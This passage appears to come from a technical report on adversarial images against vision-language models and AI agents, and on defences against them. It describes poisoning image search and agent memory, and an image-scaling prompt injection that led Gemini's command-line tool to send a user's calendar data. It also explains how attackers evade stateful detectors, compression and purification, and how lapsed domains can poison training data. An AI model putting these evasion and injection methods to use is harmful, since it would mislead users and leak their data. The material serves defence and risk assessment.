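| Encoder and collection | Exact query known: first | New wording, prepared on one query: first | New wording, prepared on several: first | New wording, prepared on several: top five |
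|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 100% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| CLIP, MSCOCO | 100% | 88.8% | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| BLIP-2, Flickr30k | 85.2% | 31.0% | 38.6% | 86.2% |
| BLIP-2, MSCOCO | 67.2% | 19.9% | 25.0% | 55.5% |

The basic attack accounted for most of the success on CLIP, and the extra wordings added about five points. The best wordings came from captions of pictures that the search system had returned, so the attacker needed to be able to use that system. Rewordings by a language model helped less.

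CLIP may be easy to fool because genuine matches don't score very highly (LAION's threshold for English pairs was only 0.28). An image perturbed to raise its score can therefore outrank them. BLIP-2 matches text and images more closely, which leaves adversarial images less room to score above genuine ones and makes the exact wording more important.

The attacker also needs the encoder's weights, but many search systems use encoders that anyone can download. Knowing how the system ranks its results helps too. When BLIP-2 used a scoring method the attack hadn't assumed, the poisoned picture came first less than 5% of the time, though it still reached the top five in at least 71% of searches on Flickr30k.

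A poisoned picture can stay in a collection for a long time because other searches continue to work, so an operator who monitors only average search quality might not notice it. On Flickr30k, CLIP ranked the right picture first for 61.1% of unrelated queries before the attack and 58.3% after it. With BLIP-2, the share fell from 85.1% to 85.0%.

The tests used collections of 1,000 and 5,000 pictures. A commercial collection may hold millions, so a poisoned picture would compete with many more good matches for a common query. Lazzaro and colleagues don't show how quickly success declines as the collection grows. From the smaller collection to the larger, CLIP's results hardly changed and BLIP-2's fell considerably, but the two collections also contain different photographs.

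A poisoned image in search results does more damage when the results go to a model instead of a person. A person who searches for a climate documentary and gets an unrelated picture can skip it. In a retrieval-augmented system, a vision-language model uses the top results as evidence for its answer. If the model is given only the first result and that is the poisoned picture, it never receives the correct one.

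### The memory of an AI agent

Some assistants keep a long-term memory of their conversations with a user. After an exchange about a meal, for example, the memory may contain the text, the photograph and a list of features calculated from both. When the user later asks what they ate, the system retrieves the records most similar to the question and gives both to the VLM.

A misleading picture in this store can affect the answer to every later question that retrieves it, without the user uploading it again or the attacker doing anything more. Questions about calories, ingredients and last week's meals may all retrieve the same record. Some systems also generate captions or summaries when they store pictures. If the altered picture produced a false caption, deleting only the picture would leave the caption in place.

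*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) tests this with an attack called LUCID, which needs no access to the agent's model, its memory or the search encoder. The researchers prepare each picture using three CLIP-type surrogate models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and leave the user's text unchanged.

They placed the altered picture in two kinds of conversation. In one, the surrounding text already described what the original picture showed, so the agent had information that could contradict the false content. In the other, the picture introduced a new topic. The table gives the success rates with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

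| Memory system | Text describes the original picture | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| AUGUSTUS | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| MuRAG | 81.5% | 75.0% |
| Mem0 | 61.8% | 37.5% |
| NGMemory | 37.2% | 81.3% |
| UniversalRAG | 79.3% | 56.3% |

The columns define success differently. For a new topic, the attack succeeds if the answer contains the attacker's false claim. Where text already describes the picture, it succeeds if the answer resembles the attacker's chosen picture, and such an answer can still be correct. The share of correct answers in those conversations fell by only about 17%, because the agent could often find the right answer in the text. The attack is therefore most harmful when the information is recorded only in a picture.

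The rates for new topics are also rough. Every one in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each memory system was tested on 16 questions. Nine successes out of 16 is consistent with a true rate from about 33% to 77%, so the ranking of the five systems could easily change in a larger test.

Bouzidi and colleagues made a more informative comparison by also storing the real picture that each perturbation was meant to imitate. Where text described the original, the real picture succeeded about 68% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the altered picture. For new topics, the two rates were almost equal. The altered picture was nearly as misleading as the one it imitated, although people would still see the original scene.

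How often the systems retrieved the altered pictures depended partly on the search encoder. Systems that used GME, an encoder trained quite differently from CLIP, still retrieved them at least 80% of the time. With SigLIP, two of the three systems tested retrieved them only 15% to 45% of the time.

LUCID requires little knowledge of the target, but the attacker still has to get the altered picture into a particular user's memory. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest using a compromised image host, malicious software between the camera and the assistant, or a web page with a picture that the agent saves. The first two require a break-in or a tampered app. A web page is easier to arrange and could reach many users if their agents save the picture.

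### Objects in front of a camera

An attacker can also put a perturbation on a printed poster, a sticker or a road sign. The camera then records it along with its surroundings, and much of the perturbation's detail may be lost.

Suppose a camera's picture is 1,000 pixels wide and covers a scene 10 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres. Each pixel covers one centimetre, so a sign 60 centimetres wide takes up 60 pixels. At 40 metres, each pixel covers four centimetres and the sign takes up only 15 pixels. A pattern of one-centimetre squares blends into its average colour at that distance, because each pixel covers 16 squares.

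Angle, light and printing cause further losses. A sign seen from 60 degrees to one side appears half as wide, which distorts the pattern. If the light drops to a quarter of its original level and the camera doesn't adjust, a difference of 16 brightness steps shrinks to about four. A camera that does adjust amplifies random noise along with the pattern. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show.

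Attackers respond with large, bold patterns, and they optimise over many simulated views:

choose δ to minimise the average over t of loss( f( t(x + δ) ) )

Here t is one combination of distance, angle and lighting, and the loss is small when the model makes the error the attacker wants. This method, expectation over transformation, favours patterns that work reasonably well from many positions over those that work perfectly from one. Han, Li and colleagues face a similar problem on web pages, where the neighbouring items change more than the viewing angle does.

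Tests on one photograph can exaggerate the danger to a vehicle, whose camera captures a sign many times as it approaches. If an attack hid a stop sign in 95% of frames, and the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in all 30 frames of a sequence would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Real frames resemble each other, so the chance could be much higher, but the attack can still fail if the model detects the sign in a few frames.

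In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars against attacks from earlier academic work. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular sign-recognition functions. However, the attacks didn't carry over well to other systems, and overall success was much lower than results on academic models had suggested.

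The researchers attribute part of the difference to a design that stores the locations of detected signs. Hiding a stop sign after the car has recognised it doesn't erase it from memory, so an attacker has to prevent recognition during the whole approach. The same design could help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, since one brief false detection might persist.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

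Resizing usually hinders attackers, but some attacks depend on it. Suppose software shrinks a 4,000-by-4,000-pixel picture to 500 by 500 by keeping every eighth pixel in each direction, so that only one pixel in 64 reaches the model. An attacker can set those pixels to form a different picture and use the other 98% to show people an ordinary photograph.

Many programs blend each chosen pixel with a few neighbours, which makes the attack harder, but most of the original's pixels still don't affect the result. Averaging over the whole block of 64 pixels uses every pixel and largely prevents the attack.

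An image-scaling attack differs from an adversarial example because the model correctly reads the resized image, which people never see. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size but not the model's weights, and the same file can work on unrelated models that receive images from the same resizing software.

Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on several Google products in August 2025, including Gemini's web interface and its command-line tool. The researchers used an image containing text that became legible only after the software shrank the image. The command-line tool treated the text as instructions and sent data from the user's calendar to the researchers. The attack also relied on their set-up, which allowed the tool to carry out such actions without the user's approval.

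### How far one image reaches

These placements differ in how many people they expose and in who can end the exposure.

| Place | What the attacker needs to know in the tests | Whom one image can affect | When the effect ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product picture or advertisement | Weights of the agent's VLM, and how it processes screenshots | Users whose agents look for that kind of item | When the site removes the picture or the operator changes to an unrelated model |
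| Social media post or wallpaper | The same | Users whose agents capture it in a screenshot | When it no longer appears on their screens |
| Picture that people share | Weights of the guard model | Each person who submits it to a service with that guard | Hard to end, since copies can keep circulating |
| Image-search collection | The encoder, often a public one | Everyone who searches for the chosen subject | When the operator finds and deletes it |
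| Agent's memory | Nothing about the target system | Usually one user, over many questions | When someone deletes the record and anything derived from it |
| Physical object | Depends on the attack | Vehicles or cameras that pass it | When someone removes it |
| Picture with hidden content | The resizing method and size | Users who submit it to a tool that resizes that way | When the developer changes the resizing |

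An attack's success rate says little about reach unless one also knows how many systems it works on. The expected number of successful attacks is roughly

N · u · s

where N is the number of times a system encounters the image, u is the share of those systems that are vulnerable and s is the success rate on them. Suppose 10,000 agents looking for a carpet visit a page with an altered product picture. If 2% of them use the VLM for which the attacker prepared it, or a close relative, and the attack works 85% of the time on those, it diverts 170 agents. An image that worked only 5% of the time but on every model would divert 500.

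## Detecting and neutralising adversarial images at the input

The operator of a deployed model can't stop people from making adversarial images, but every image passes through the operator's software before the model processes it. The software can compare the image with earlier uploads, look for traces of a perturbation, or alter the image to try to remove any perturbation. The operator can also train the model to resist small changes to its input.

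### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A query attack sends the target many versions of one picture. Each version may look harmless, but unrelated customers rarely upload pictures that differ by only a few colour steps, so the series stands out. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) presents a stateful detector that looks for such series.

Comparing whole pictures would be too slow. The researchers needed 23 minutes to compare one picture with a million earlier ones. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead:

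1. It rounds every colour value to one of a few levels, 50 steps apart, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It writes the picture out as one long row of numbers and takes every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for larger pictures). It then applies a cryptographic hash function to each run, together with a secret random number. A picture 32 pixels square has 3,072 values and gives 3,053 hashes.
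3. It sorts the hashes and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
4. It looks up the fingerprint among those of earlier queries from all accounts, and flags the picture if it shares more than 25 hashes with any of them.

If D of a picture's N hashes differ from those of an earlier picture, the expected number of matches in the fingerprint is roughly

50 · (N − D) / N

When a change to an image affects a tenth of its hashes, about 45 of the 50 in its fingerprint still match. Two unrelated photographs share almost none. The secret number prevents an attacker from working out which parts of a picture the fingerprint covers.

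Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image classifiers with five kinds of query attack. It detected every attack, usually after two to seven queries. The Boundary attack took the longest to detect, at 19 to 48 queries, because it starts from a very different picture. When Blacklight rejected each query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

Rejecting queries works better than banning accounts, because an attacker can continue from a new account. An older stateful detector cleared its records after each detection and relied on bans. It recognised less than 2% of the attack queries, and attackers who switched accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

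Blacklight doesn't change the model or the picture, so the answers to accepted queries are as accurate as before. Searching 100,000 fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, and a million fingerprints take up about 2 GB. The operator deletes all stored fingerprints regularly, for example once a day. An attacker could wait for each deletion before sending another query, but the fastest attack in the tests would then have taken about three years.

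The attacks in these tests usually needed hundreds or thousands of queries, but newer attacks need far fewer. To imitate more efficient attacks, the researchers kept only ten queries from each attack. Blacklight still detected at least 91% of attacks for three of the five types, but only 48% and 31% for the other two.

### Harmless pictures that resemble each other

Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of the pictures in standard test collections, but those collections contain few near-copies, which are common in real use. A security camera sends almost the same view every second, a customer retries a failed upload, and thousands of people share the same meme. Blacklight would match all of these with earlier queries. An operator can handle exact copies by returning the stored answer, which gives an attacker no new information, but this doesn't help with camera frames, which differ slightly.

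*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check that uses the model's confidence scores. In a query attack, the attacker bases each picture on the model's answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to follow a trend. The confidence in "cat" might fall from 0.91 to 0.89, 0.86 and then 0.84. Across frames from a fixed camera, it is more likely to vary without a pattern.

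Their method first collects groups of similar queries, using a randomised version of Blacklight's comparison. Once a group has at least 15 queries, it applies a standard statistical test, the Ljung–Box test, to the scores:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ_k ρ_k² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of scores, and ρ_k is the correlation between each score and the one k places earlier. Scores that follow a trend give a large Q. The method flags the group if unrelated scores would produce a Q that large less than 2.5% of the time.

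The table shows how many of 100 sequences, each with 50 queries, each detector flagged on an ImageNet classifier. Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight both with its recommended settings and with settings they had tuned for overall accuracy.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with varying random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
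| Camera frames | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning removed Blacklight's false alarms, but it then missed more than half of the attacks.

In a second test, Lee and colleagues hid attack queries among 7,000 harmless pictures, of which 2,000 were camera frames. On ImageNet, the new method detected nearly all the attack queries and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless pictures, compared with 91% and 42% for Blacklight. On CIFAR-10, the new method detected every attack query without a false alarm, while Blacklight detected 97% and wrongly flagged 31%. (The paper's introduction sets the new method against rates of 97% and 42%, which come from different datasets.)

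These false alarm rates depend heavily on the share of camera frames. A detector that flagged every frame and nothing else would have a false alarm rate of 29%, close to Blacklight's result on CIFAR-10. A service that receives few similar pictures should see far fewer false alarms from either method. Shuffling the frames also helped the new method by removing any trend. The method passed the earlier test with successive frames, but a camera filming a street at dusk might still produce scores that drift steadily downwards.

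The second check adds little overhead. The whole method took about 5 milliseconds per ImageNet query on an ordinary processor and used less than 26 MB of memory. But the second check delays detection until about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. That may be too late, since DPAttack needed only about 20 queries on average to fool commercial labelling services. The method also needs a confidence score for a fixed category, which a VLM that answers in sentences doesn't naturally produce.

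### Attacks that leave no series to find

A transfer attack may need only one upload, so there may be no earlier query to compare it with. If the attack fails and the attacker tries again with a different photograph, the second upload won't resemble the first. In 2020, Li and colleagues considered this a minor gap, because transfer attacks rarely succeeded and adversarial training seemed to stop them. That judgement is out of date, because IAU-FOA, the transfer attack by Jia and colleagues, often fools recent commercial models.

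Query attacks can also escape detection. Liu and colleagues ran Blacklight with its official settings against several label-only attacks, allowing each 100 queries per picture. Blacklight detected the older attacks 95% to 100% of the time and the standard version of DPAttack about three quarters of the time. It never detected a randomised version of DPAttack, which fooled the classifier on 43% of the pictures.

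Lee and colleagues also evaded Blacklight, using an existing method that probes a stateful detector before the attack starts. Within 50,000 queries, two attacks prepared this way succeeded on 35% and 55% of ImageNet pictures. Neither succeeded against the similarity check in the researchers' own new method, although they used only 20 pictures from each dataset. They didn't test the randomised DPAttack, so it is unclear whether their method would detect it.

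Stateful detection is still worth having on a service that returns labels or scores, because it stops the older attacks that anyone can download. It offers little protection against attackers who prepare images offline or design their attacks around the detector.

### Looking for traces in a single picture

A single-image detector analyses each picture by itself, so in principle it can catch a transfer attack. Many such detectors measure spatial frequencies. The discrete cosine transform describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture. Ordinary photographs consist mostly of the broad patterns, and a perturbation may add an unusual amount of a finer pattern.

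Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, trained a small classifier for each of four query attacks to tell that attack's images from unaltered ones by their frequencies. They also checked how many adversarial images kept nearly all their effect after JPEG compression. One of the attacks, their own ECLIPSE, smooths its perturbation so that neighbouring pixels change together.

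| Attack | Detector's AUC | Adversarial pictures found | Little affected by JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.96 | 91% | 15% |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.73 | 47% | 1% |
| SimBA | 0.63 | 26% | 2% |
| ECLIPSE | 0.50 | 1% | 19% |

The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial picture higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector for ECLIPSE did no better than that, even though its training data included ECLIPSE pictures. It was still right 87% of the time because most of the test pictures were clean. Operators should therefore judge a detector by the share of attacks it finds and how often it raises false alarms, not by its overall accuracy.

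The study is small, with 150 pictures per attack and one target model. Its results show how much a detector's success can vary from one attack to another. All four attacks were query attacks, so the study didn't test whether such a detector would recognise the feature-matching perturbations that people use against VLMs.

Frequency detectors need little computing and leave accepted pictures unchanged. Their main drawback is false alarms, which attackers can exploit by altering a picture so that it triggers the detector and the service refuses an innocent user. An attacker who knows the detector can also evade it by including its score when calculating the perturbation, as Wu and colleagues did to get past a CLIP filter for training data.

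### Compressing, filtering and rebuilding the picture

An operator can skip detection and process every picture in a way that preserves what people see but may damage a perturbation. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Jia and colleagues tested six such defences against three transfer attacks. The table gives average success rates over six commercial models, with 100 pairs of pictures per model.

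| Defence | What it does | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | Discards fine detail | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Bit-depth reduction | Reduces 256 colour levels to 16 | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | Rebuilds the picture with smaller differences between neighbouring pixels | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
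| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds the picture with a neural network | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | Replaces each value with the middle one of the nine around it | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | Uses a neural network to predict each pixel's clean colour from its surroundings | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |

The best defences roughly halved the success of the two older attacks but reduced IAU-FOA's by less than a third. A simple median filter did about as well as the two neural networks. JPEG compression, which many websites apply anyway, made little difference.

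A perturbation can survive bit-depth reduction. Reducing pixel values from 256 levels to 16 leaves neighbouring levels 17 steps apart. These attacks can change a value by up to 16 steps, nearly the whole gap, so the altered value often rounds to a different level than the original would.

IAU-FOA's rates here are probably somewhat too high, because Jia and colleagues chose its settings in tests of the same size on the same six models. But the attack has no step designed to beat any of these defences, and an attacker who expected one could add it.

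Attackers can make an attack much more effective by adapting it to a known defence. JPEG compression stopped Wu and colleagues' original attack on captioners, but not the version that simulated the compression. Attackers can prepare for resizing in the same way, and those who target web agents already do.

JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and median filtering take only milliseconds, but they remove detail that the model may need. A median filter that covers three by three pixels erases a line one pixel wide, because the line supplies only three of the nine values and the median therefore comes from the background. This hardly matters for a photograph of a cat, but it could make small print in a scanned document unreadable. The comparison by Jia and colleagues covers only the success of the attacks, so an operator would have to measure separately how much these methods worsen the model's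 ordinary answers.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Diffusion purification uses such a model to clean a picture. The software first mixes noise into the picture:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

Here x is the uploaded picture with its colour values rescaled from −1 to 1, z is random noise, and a sets how much of the picture remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise. Because it was trained on ordinary pictures, it tends to fill in ordinary detail and leave out the perturbation.

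If a is 0.8, the picture keeps 89% of its contrast, and the noise typically changes each colour value by about 57 steps out of 255. The perturbation, at most 14 steps after the mixing, is much weaker than the noise. But the noise also hides small details of the original, such as distant faces and lettering, and the diffusion model has to generate replacements for them. A higher a adds less noise, which preserves more of the real detail but also more of the perturbation.

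In the captioning tests by Wu and colleagues, the purifier DiffPure stopped nearly all the poison but made the captions much worse. It also took about 45 seconds per picture. A developer preparing a dataset might accept that delay, but few people would wait that long for a chatbot to look at a photograph.

This was also not a full test against an adaptive attacker, because Wu and colleagues designed their perturbations to survive JPEG compression and a CLIP filter, not DiffPure. An attacker with a copy of the purifier could include it when computing the perturbation and look for one that works for many samples of noise. This takes far more computing than simulating JPEG compression, because each round runs the diffusion model, but the attacker can do it offline and only needs to do it once per picture.

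Jia and colleagues tested six defences, but none was a diffusion purifier, which adds noise to an image and then regenerates the missing detail. ComDefend and DISCO also rebuild the image with a neural network, but they don't use this process, so their weak results against IAU-FOA don't show how well diffusion purification would work on current commercial models.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the picture. For each training picture x with the correct answer y, the software looks for the perturbation that causes the largest error, then adjusts the model's weights w to reduce that error:

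choose w to minimise the average of max loss( F_w(x + δ), y ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. In practice, the software approximates the worst perturbation in a few rounds. Each round costs about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with ten rounds takes roughly eleven times as long. Once training is over, the model answers as quickly as any other model of its size.

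An adversarially trained model learns to rely less on patterns that a small change can reverse. Some of those patterns are useful on ordinary pictures, so the model is usually less accurate on such pictures. The protection also depends on the largest change allowed in training. A model trained to withstand changes of 4 steps may fail at 16, and its resistance to small changes is little evidence that it will withstand patches or stickers that change a few pixels completely.

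Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack on adversarially trained classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 queries. It fooled the ImageNet model on about half of the pictures and the CIFAR-10 model on 21% to 23%. Under the same limit, it fooled ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier without adversarial training, on 97.5%. The two ImageNet models have different designs, so the comparison is loose, but the training seems to have helped considerably. These attacks adapt to the model because each query uses the model's latest output. But they receive only labels, so an attacker who has the weights would probably do better.

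Adversarial training is harder to apply to a VLM than to a classifier. The developer has to decide which errors in an open-ended answer count, and generating adversarial images throughout a very large training run takes a lot of compute. Adversarially training only the image encoder takes less compute and protects the part that most transfer attacks target. A company that buys access to a closed model can't do either and has to rely on the provider.

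### What tests with deceptive web pages add

Screenshots of deceptive web pages can also mislead AI agents. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 attack pages modelled on ten real websites. Each page shows a pop-up that looks routine, such as a request to sign in again. Its button leads to a page or file that the attacker controls, but the destination appears only in the page's code, not in the screenshot.

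The researchers tested three kinds of defence: detectors that examine the page for malicious content, action guards that check whether the agent's next step fits the user's request, and warnings in the agent's instructions to ignore suspicious content. For each page, the attacker had up to ten rounds to revise the pop-up using the defence's responses. An attack counted as a full success only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as typing into a false sign-in form, before any alarm was raised.

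The attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that see only screenshots (ten defence set-ups) and against agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links (eleven). Attacks that worked on one agent also worked on others without further changes. The test favours the attacker, who may not get such useful feedback from a real service. Even so, the results suggest that a defence's success against a fixed set of attack pages is a poor guide to how well it will work against an attacker who keeps revising them.

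Zhang and colleagues excluded pixel perturbations, so the 92% doesn't measure how often an attack like WebMirage would get past these defences. A detector that looks for suspicious wording has even less to find in a slightly altered product photograph. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, WAInjectBench, in which some detectors recognised visible perturbations and explicit instructions but largely failed when the perturbation was imperceptible or the attack contained no explicit instructions.

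Action guards, which judge what the agent is about to do, could miss an attack whose result fits the user's request. WebMirage, for example, makes an agent shopping for a carpet choose the attacker's carpet. A guard that reads the same screenshot could also misread the altered picture. Using a guard from a different model family should reduce that risk, since WebMirage's images rarely worked across families. It would help less against deceptive wording, which can mislead many models at once.

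### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

If some adversarial images will always get through, the operator can still limit the damage they do. For a system that acts on a model's answers, the expected loss each time it meets such an image is

P(model is fooled) · P(the action goes ahead) · cost of the action

Detection and purification reduce only the chance that an altered image fools the model. Suppose an altered image fools a shopping agent 60% of the time, and the agent can spend $500 without asking. The expected loss is up to $300. If the agent can spend at most $50 and the user notices three out of four wrong purchases before approving them, the expected loss falls to at most $7.50, even though the model is just as easy to fool.

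These limits work because they don't depend on detecting the adversarial image. A rule that blocks downloads from unknown websites applies whether a perturbation, a deceptive pop-up or an ordinary mistake led the agent to the site. An agent without access to the user's passwords can't type them into a false sign-in form. The theft of calendar data that Trail of Bits demonstrated needed a tool that could act without the user's approval.

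An approval step has to show the user information that the image can't influence. If an agent that has been fooled by an image describes the purchase itself, it repeats its mistake, for example by writing "buying the carpet you asked for". The seller's name, the price and the web address should come directly from the checkout page, so the user can compare them with the original request. In content moderation, a marketplace can send the first few listings from every new account to a human reviewer, even when the model finds nothing wrong.

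Each limit makes the system less convenient, and people who have to approve every click soon stop reading the requests. It therefore makes sense to ask for approval only before actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as payments, messages to other people and changes to an account. These measures don't help when the harm comes from someone believing a false answer. A blind person who asks what is on a medicine label may act on a false description, even though the software took no action that a rule could block.

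## Choosing and testing defences for a particular system

The company in this section is invented. So are its figures, apart from those that come from a named study.

The company runs an online marketplace for second-hand furniture. A VLM writes descriptions of the listings and blocks banned items, such as weapons and recalled cots. The company started from a model that anyone can download. Each month it downloads 10 million captioned images using a public index of web addresses and captions, and fine-tunes the previous month's version of the model on them. The index's publisher adds about 200,000 entries a month and removes about as many dead ones. Customers upload 20,000 pictures a day. The same model also runs an agent that reads suppliers' web pages and orders packaging and spare parts, spending up to $500 at a time without approval.

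### The company's routes

| Route | What the attacker must control | What is exposed | Harm if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload a picture | A customer account | The attacker's own listings, out of 20,000 pictures a day | A banned item goes on sale |
| Alter a picture on a supplier's page | One product picture or advertisement | Every visit the agent makes to that page | The agent orders the wrong goods, for up to $500 a time |
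| Buy lapsed domains in the index | Domains costing about $1,000 | About 5,000 training images (0.05%) | All customers get wrong answers for a month or more |
| Publish pictures for the index to collect | Websites that its crawler visits | Part of the 200,000 new entries a month (2%) | The same |
| Edit Wikipedia just before a snapshot | Wikipedia accounts and good timing | The 300,000 entries (3%) that come from Wikipedia | The same |

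The figure of 5,000 images is based on the assumption that the index has the same proportion of cheap lapsed domains as LAION-400M had in 2022. Wikipedia is the hardest route. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed edit has a 6.5% chance of entering a snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would need about 4,600 edits to get 300 false captions into the snapshot, and editors would notice long before the attacker made that many.

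The company doesn't train on its customers' uploads, and it should not start. The NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists three documented cases of real-world poisoning: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders sent them.

### Ranking the routes

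To compare the routes, the company multiplies the number of attempts it expects through each one in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the loss if it does.

| Route | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 1,000 | 60% | $40 | $24,000 |
| Suppliers' pages | 5 | 80% | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Lapsed domains | 0.1 | 50% | $150,000 | $7,500 |
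| Published pictures | 0.5 | 5% | $150,000 | $3,750 |
| Wikipedia edits | 0.1 | 1% | $150,000 | $150 |

The first three chances of success roughly match earlier results by Jia and colleagues on uploads to commercial models, by Han, Li and colleagues on web agents, and by Carlini and colleagues on swapped pictures. The figure for suppliers' pages assumes that the attacker prepares the picture using a publicly downloadable model closely related to the company's.

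The numbers of attempts are guesses, and the ranking depends on them. If someone tried the lapsed-domain attack once a year instead of once in ten years, its expected loss would be $75,000 and it would move to the top. Nobody has the data to say which guess is better, so it makes sense to start with measures that are cheap enough to be worthwhile under either guess, even if they protect a route in the middle of the table.

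### Defences in order of cost

The measure that takes the least work is for the company to keep the pictures it already has and download only the 200,000 new entries, instead of downloading the same pictures again every month. This takes two days of programming and prevents anyone who later buys the domain behind an old entry from using it to alter the training data.

It does nothing about pictures that somebody swapped before the last download, so the company next compares its stored files with the hashes in the index. Suppose 6 million of the 10 million match. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK advise discarding every file that doesn't match. The company would then lose 40% of its data, probably mostly harmless pictures that a website had compressed or resized. Instead, it discards the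 mismatched files from domains that have changed owner since the index listed them, and sends the rest through its filters as new pictures of unknown origin. This is weaker than the official advice, because it still accepts some pictures from a site that someone has broken into.

The company also records each picture's address, caption, hash and download time, and the date the domain's current registration began. The agencies recommend keeping these records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not alter. If someone permanently crops or resizes a picture, the new version gets its own entry. Software checks the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database. After an incident, the records let the company find everything else that came from the same source, though they don't keep poison out.

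The company also makes two easy changes. It lowers the agent's spending limit to $50 and asks an employee to approve anything larger. It starts each month's fine-tuning from the original open model instead of last month's version, so that poison from one month doesn't carry over in the weights.

New entries need filtering even when their hashes match. The company accepts at most 100 pictures in total from any website that is new to the index, removes duplicates and discards pairs with a poor CLIP match. Because only 200,000 entries arrive each month, it can also run a slower filter such as TraceGuard. TraceGuard would discard about 11,000 clean pairs a month at the average rate Li and colleagues measured.

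Protecting uploads costs more. A part-time reviewer who checks the first listings from every new account costs $25,000 a year, slightly more than the total expected loss from adversarial uploads. The company hires one anyway, because the reviewer also catches sellers who crop or cover part of a banned item.

It decides against diffusion purification. DiffPure took 45 seconds per picture in tests by Wu and colleagues, so processing 20,000 uploads a day would need 11 graphics cards. The process could also blur the labels and serial numbers that identify a recalled cot.

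### Auditing the index for lapsed domains

The company should test each measure before relying on it. For the index, it first extracts every domain and counts how many of the pictures each one hosts. It then looks up each domain from two networks, and repeats the lookups a few weeks later so that a temporary fault doesn't count as an expiry. If a domain doesn't exist, the company asks a registrar whether it is for sale and at what price. If the domain does exist, the company checks whether the current registration began after the index listed the picture.

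Domains that have changed hands matter more than expired ones to a company that already has its files, because a new owner may have supplied a swapped picture before the company downloaded it. Expired domains that are still for sale are a threat to future downloads. Suppose the audit finds 42,000 pictures on expired domains and 55,000 on domains with a newer registration, and that 9,000 of the 55,000 fail the hash check. The company removes those 9,000 and checks what their captions have in common, because an attacker needs many captions on one subject. If 800 of the captions mention cots, someone may have chosen those domains deliberately.

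The audit fails if the training set still contains any picture that comes from a domain with a new owner and doesn't match its hash.

A separate test shows whether the download software enforces the hashes. The company sets up a domain, adds 100 file addresses from it to a private copy of the index with their hashes, and then changes the files. The software should reject all 100, and accepting even one is a failure because a hash comparison has no expected error rate. The test addresses must stay out of the public index, where other people could download the altered files.

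### Planting marked samples

The company adds harmless test samples to a copy of one month's new entries to measure what the filters remove. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar method used by privacy researchers, who insert artificial examples called canaries into training data and check whether traces of them appear in the model's output.

The company makes 300 samples of each of four kinds from its own photographs:

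- pictures with a false caption, such as a chair described as a desk
- pictures with a small patch and a false caption
- cropped and recoloured copies of one picture, with different captions
- pictures with accurate captions and a perturbation that moves their features towards another object

The company marks the samples by recording their hashes in a private list, because a visible mark or a caption with an invented word could make them easier to filter out than real poison. After the test, the company deletes the copy and checks the real training set against the list. If it finds any of the samples there, it aborts the training run.

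How many samples a filter may miss depends on how many an attacker could supply. Suppose an attacker runs 20 new websites. With the limit of 100 pictures each, they can submit 2,000. The company wants fewer than 100 to get through, which is a third of the number that planted a backdoor about half the time in the tests by Carlini and Terzis. The highest acceptable miss rate is therefore

100 / 2,000 = 5%

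With 300 samples of one kind, the filters pass if they miss no more than eight. Filters with a true miss rate of 5% would pass only about 3% of the time. The company applies the limit to each kind separately because an average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

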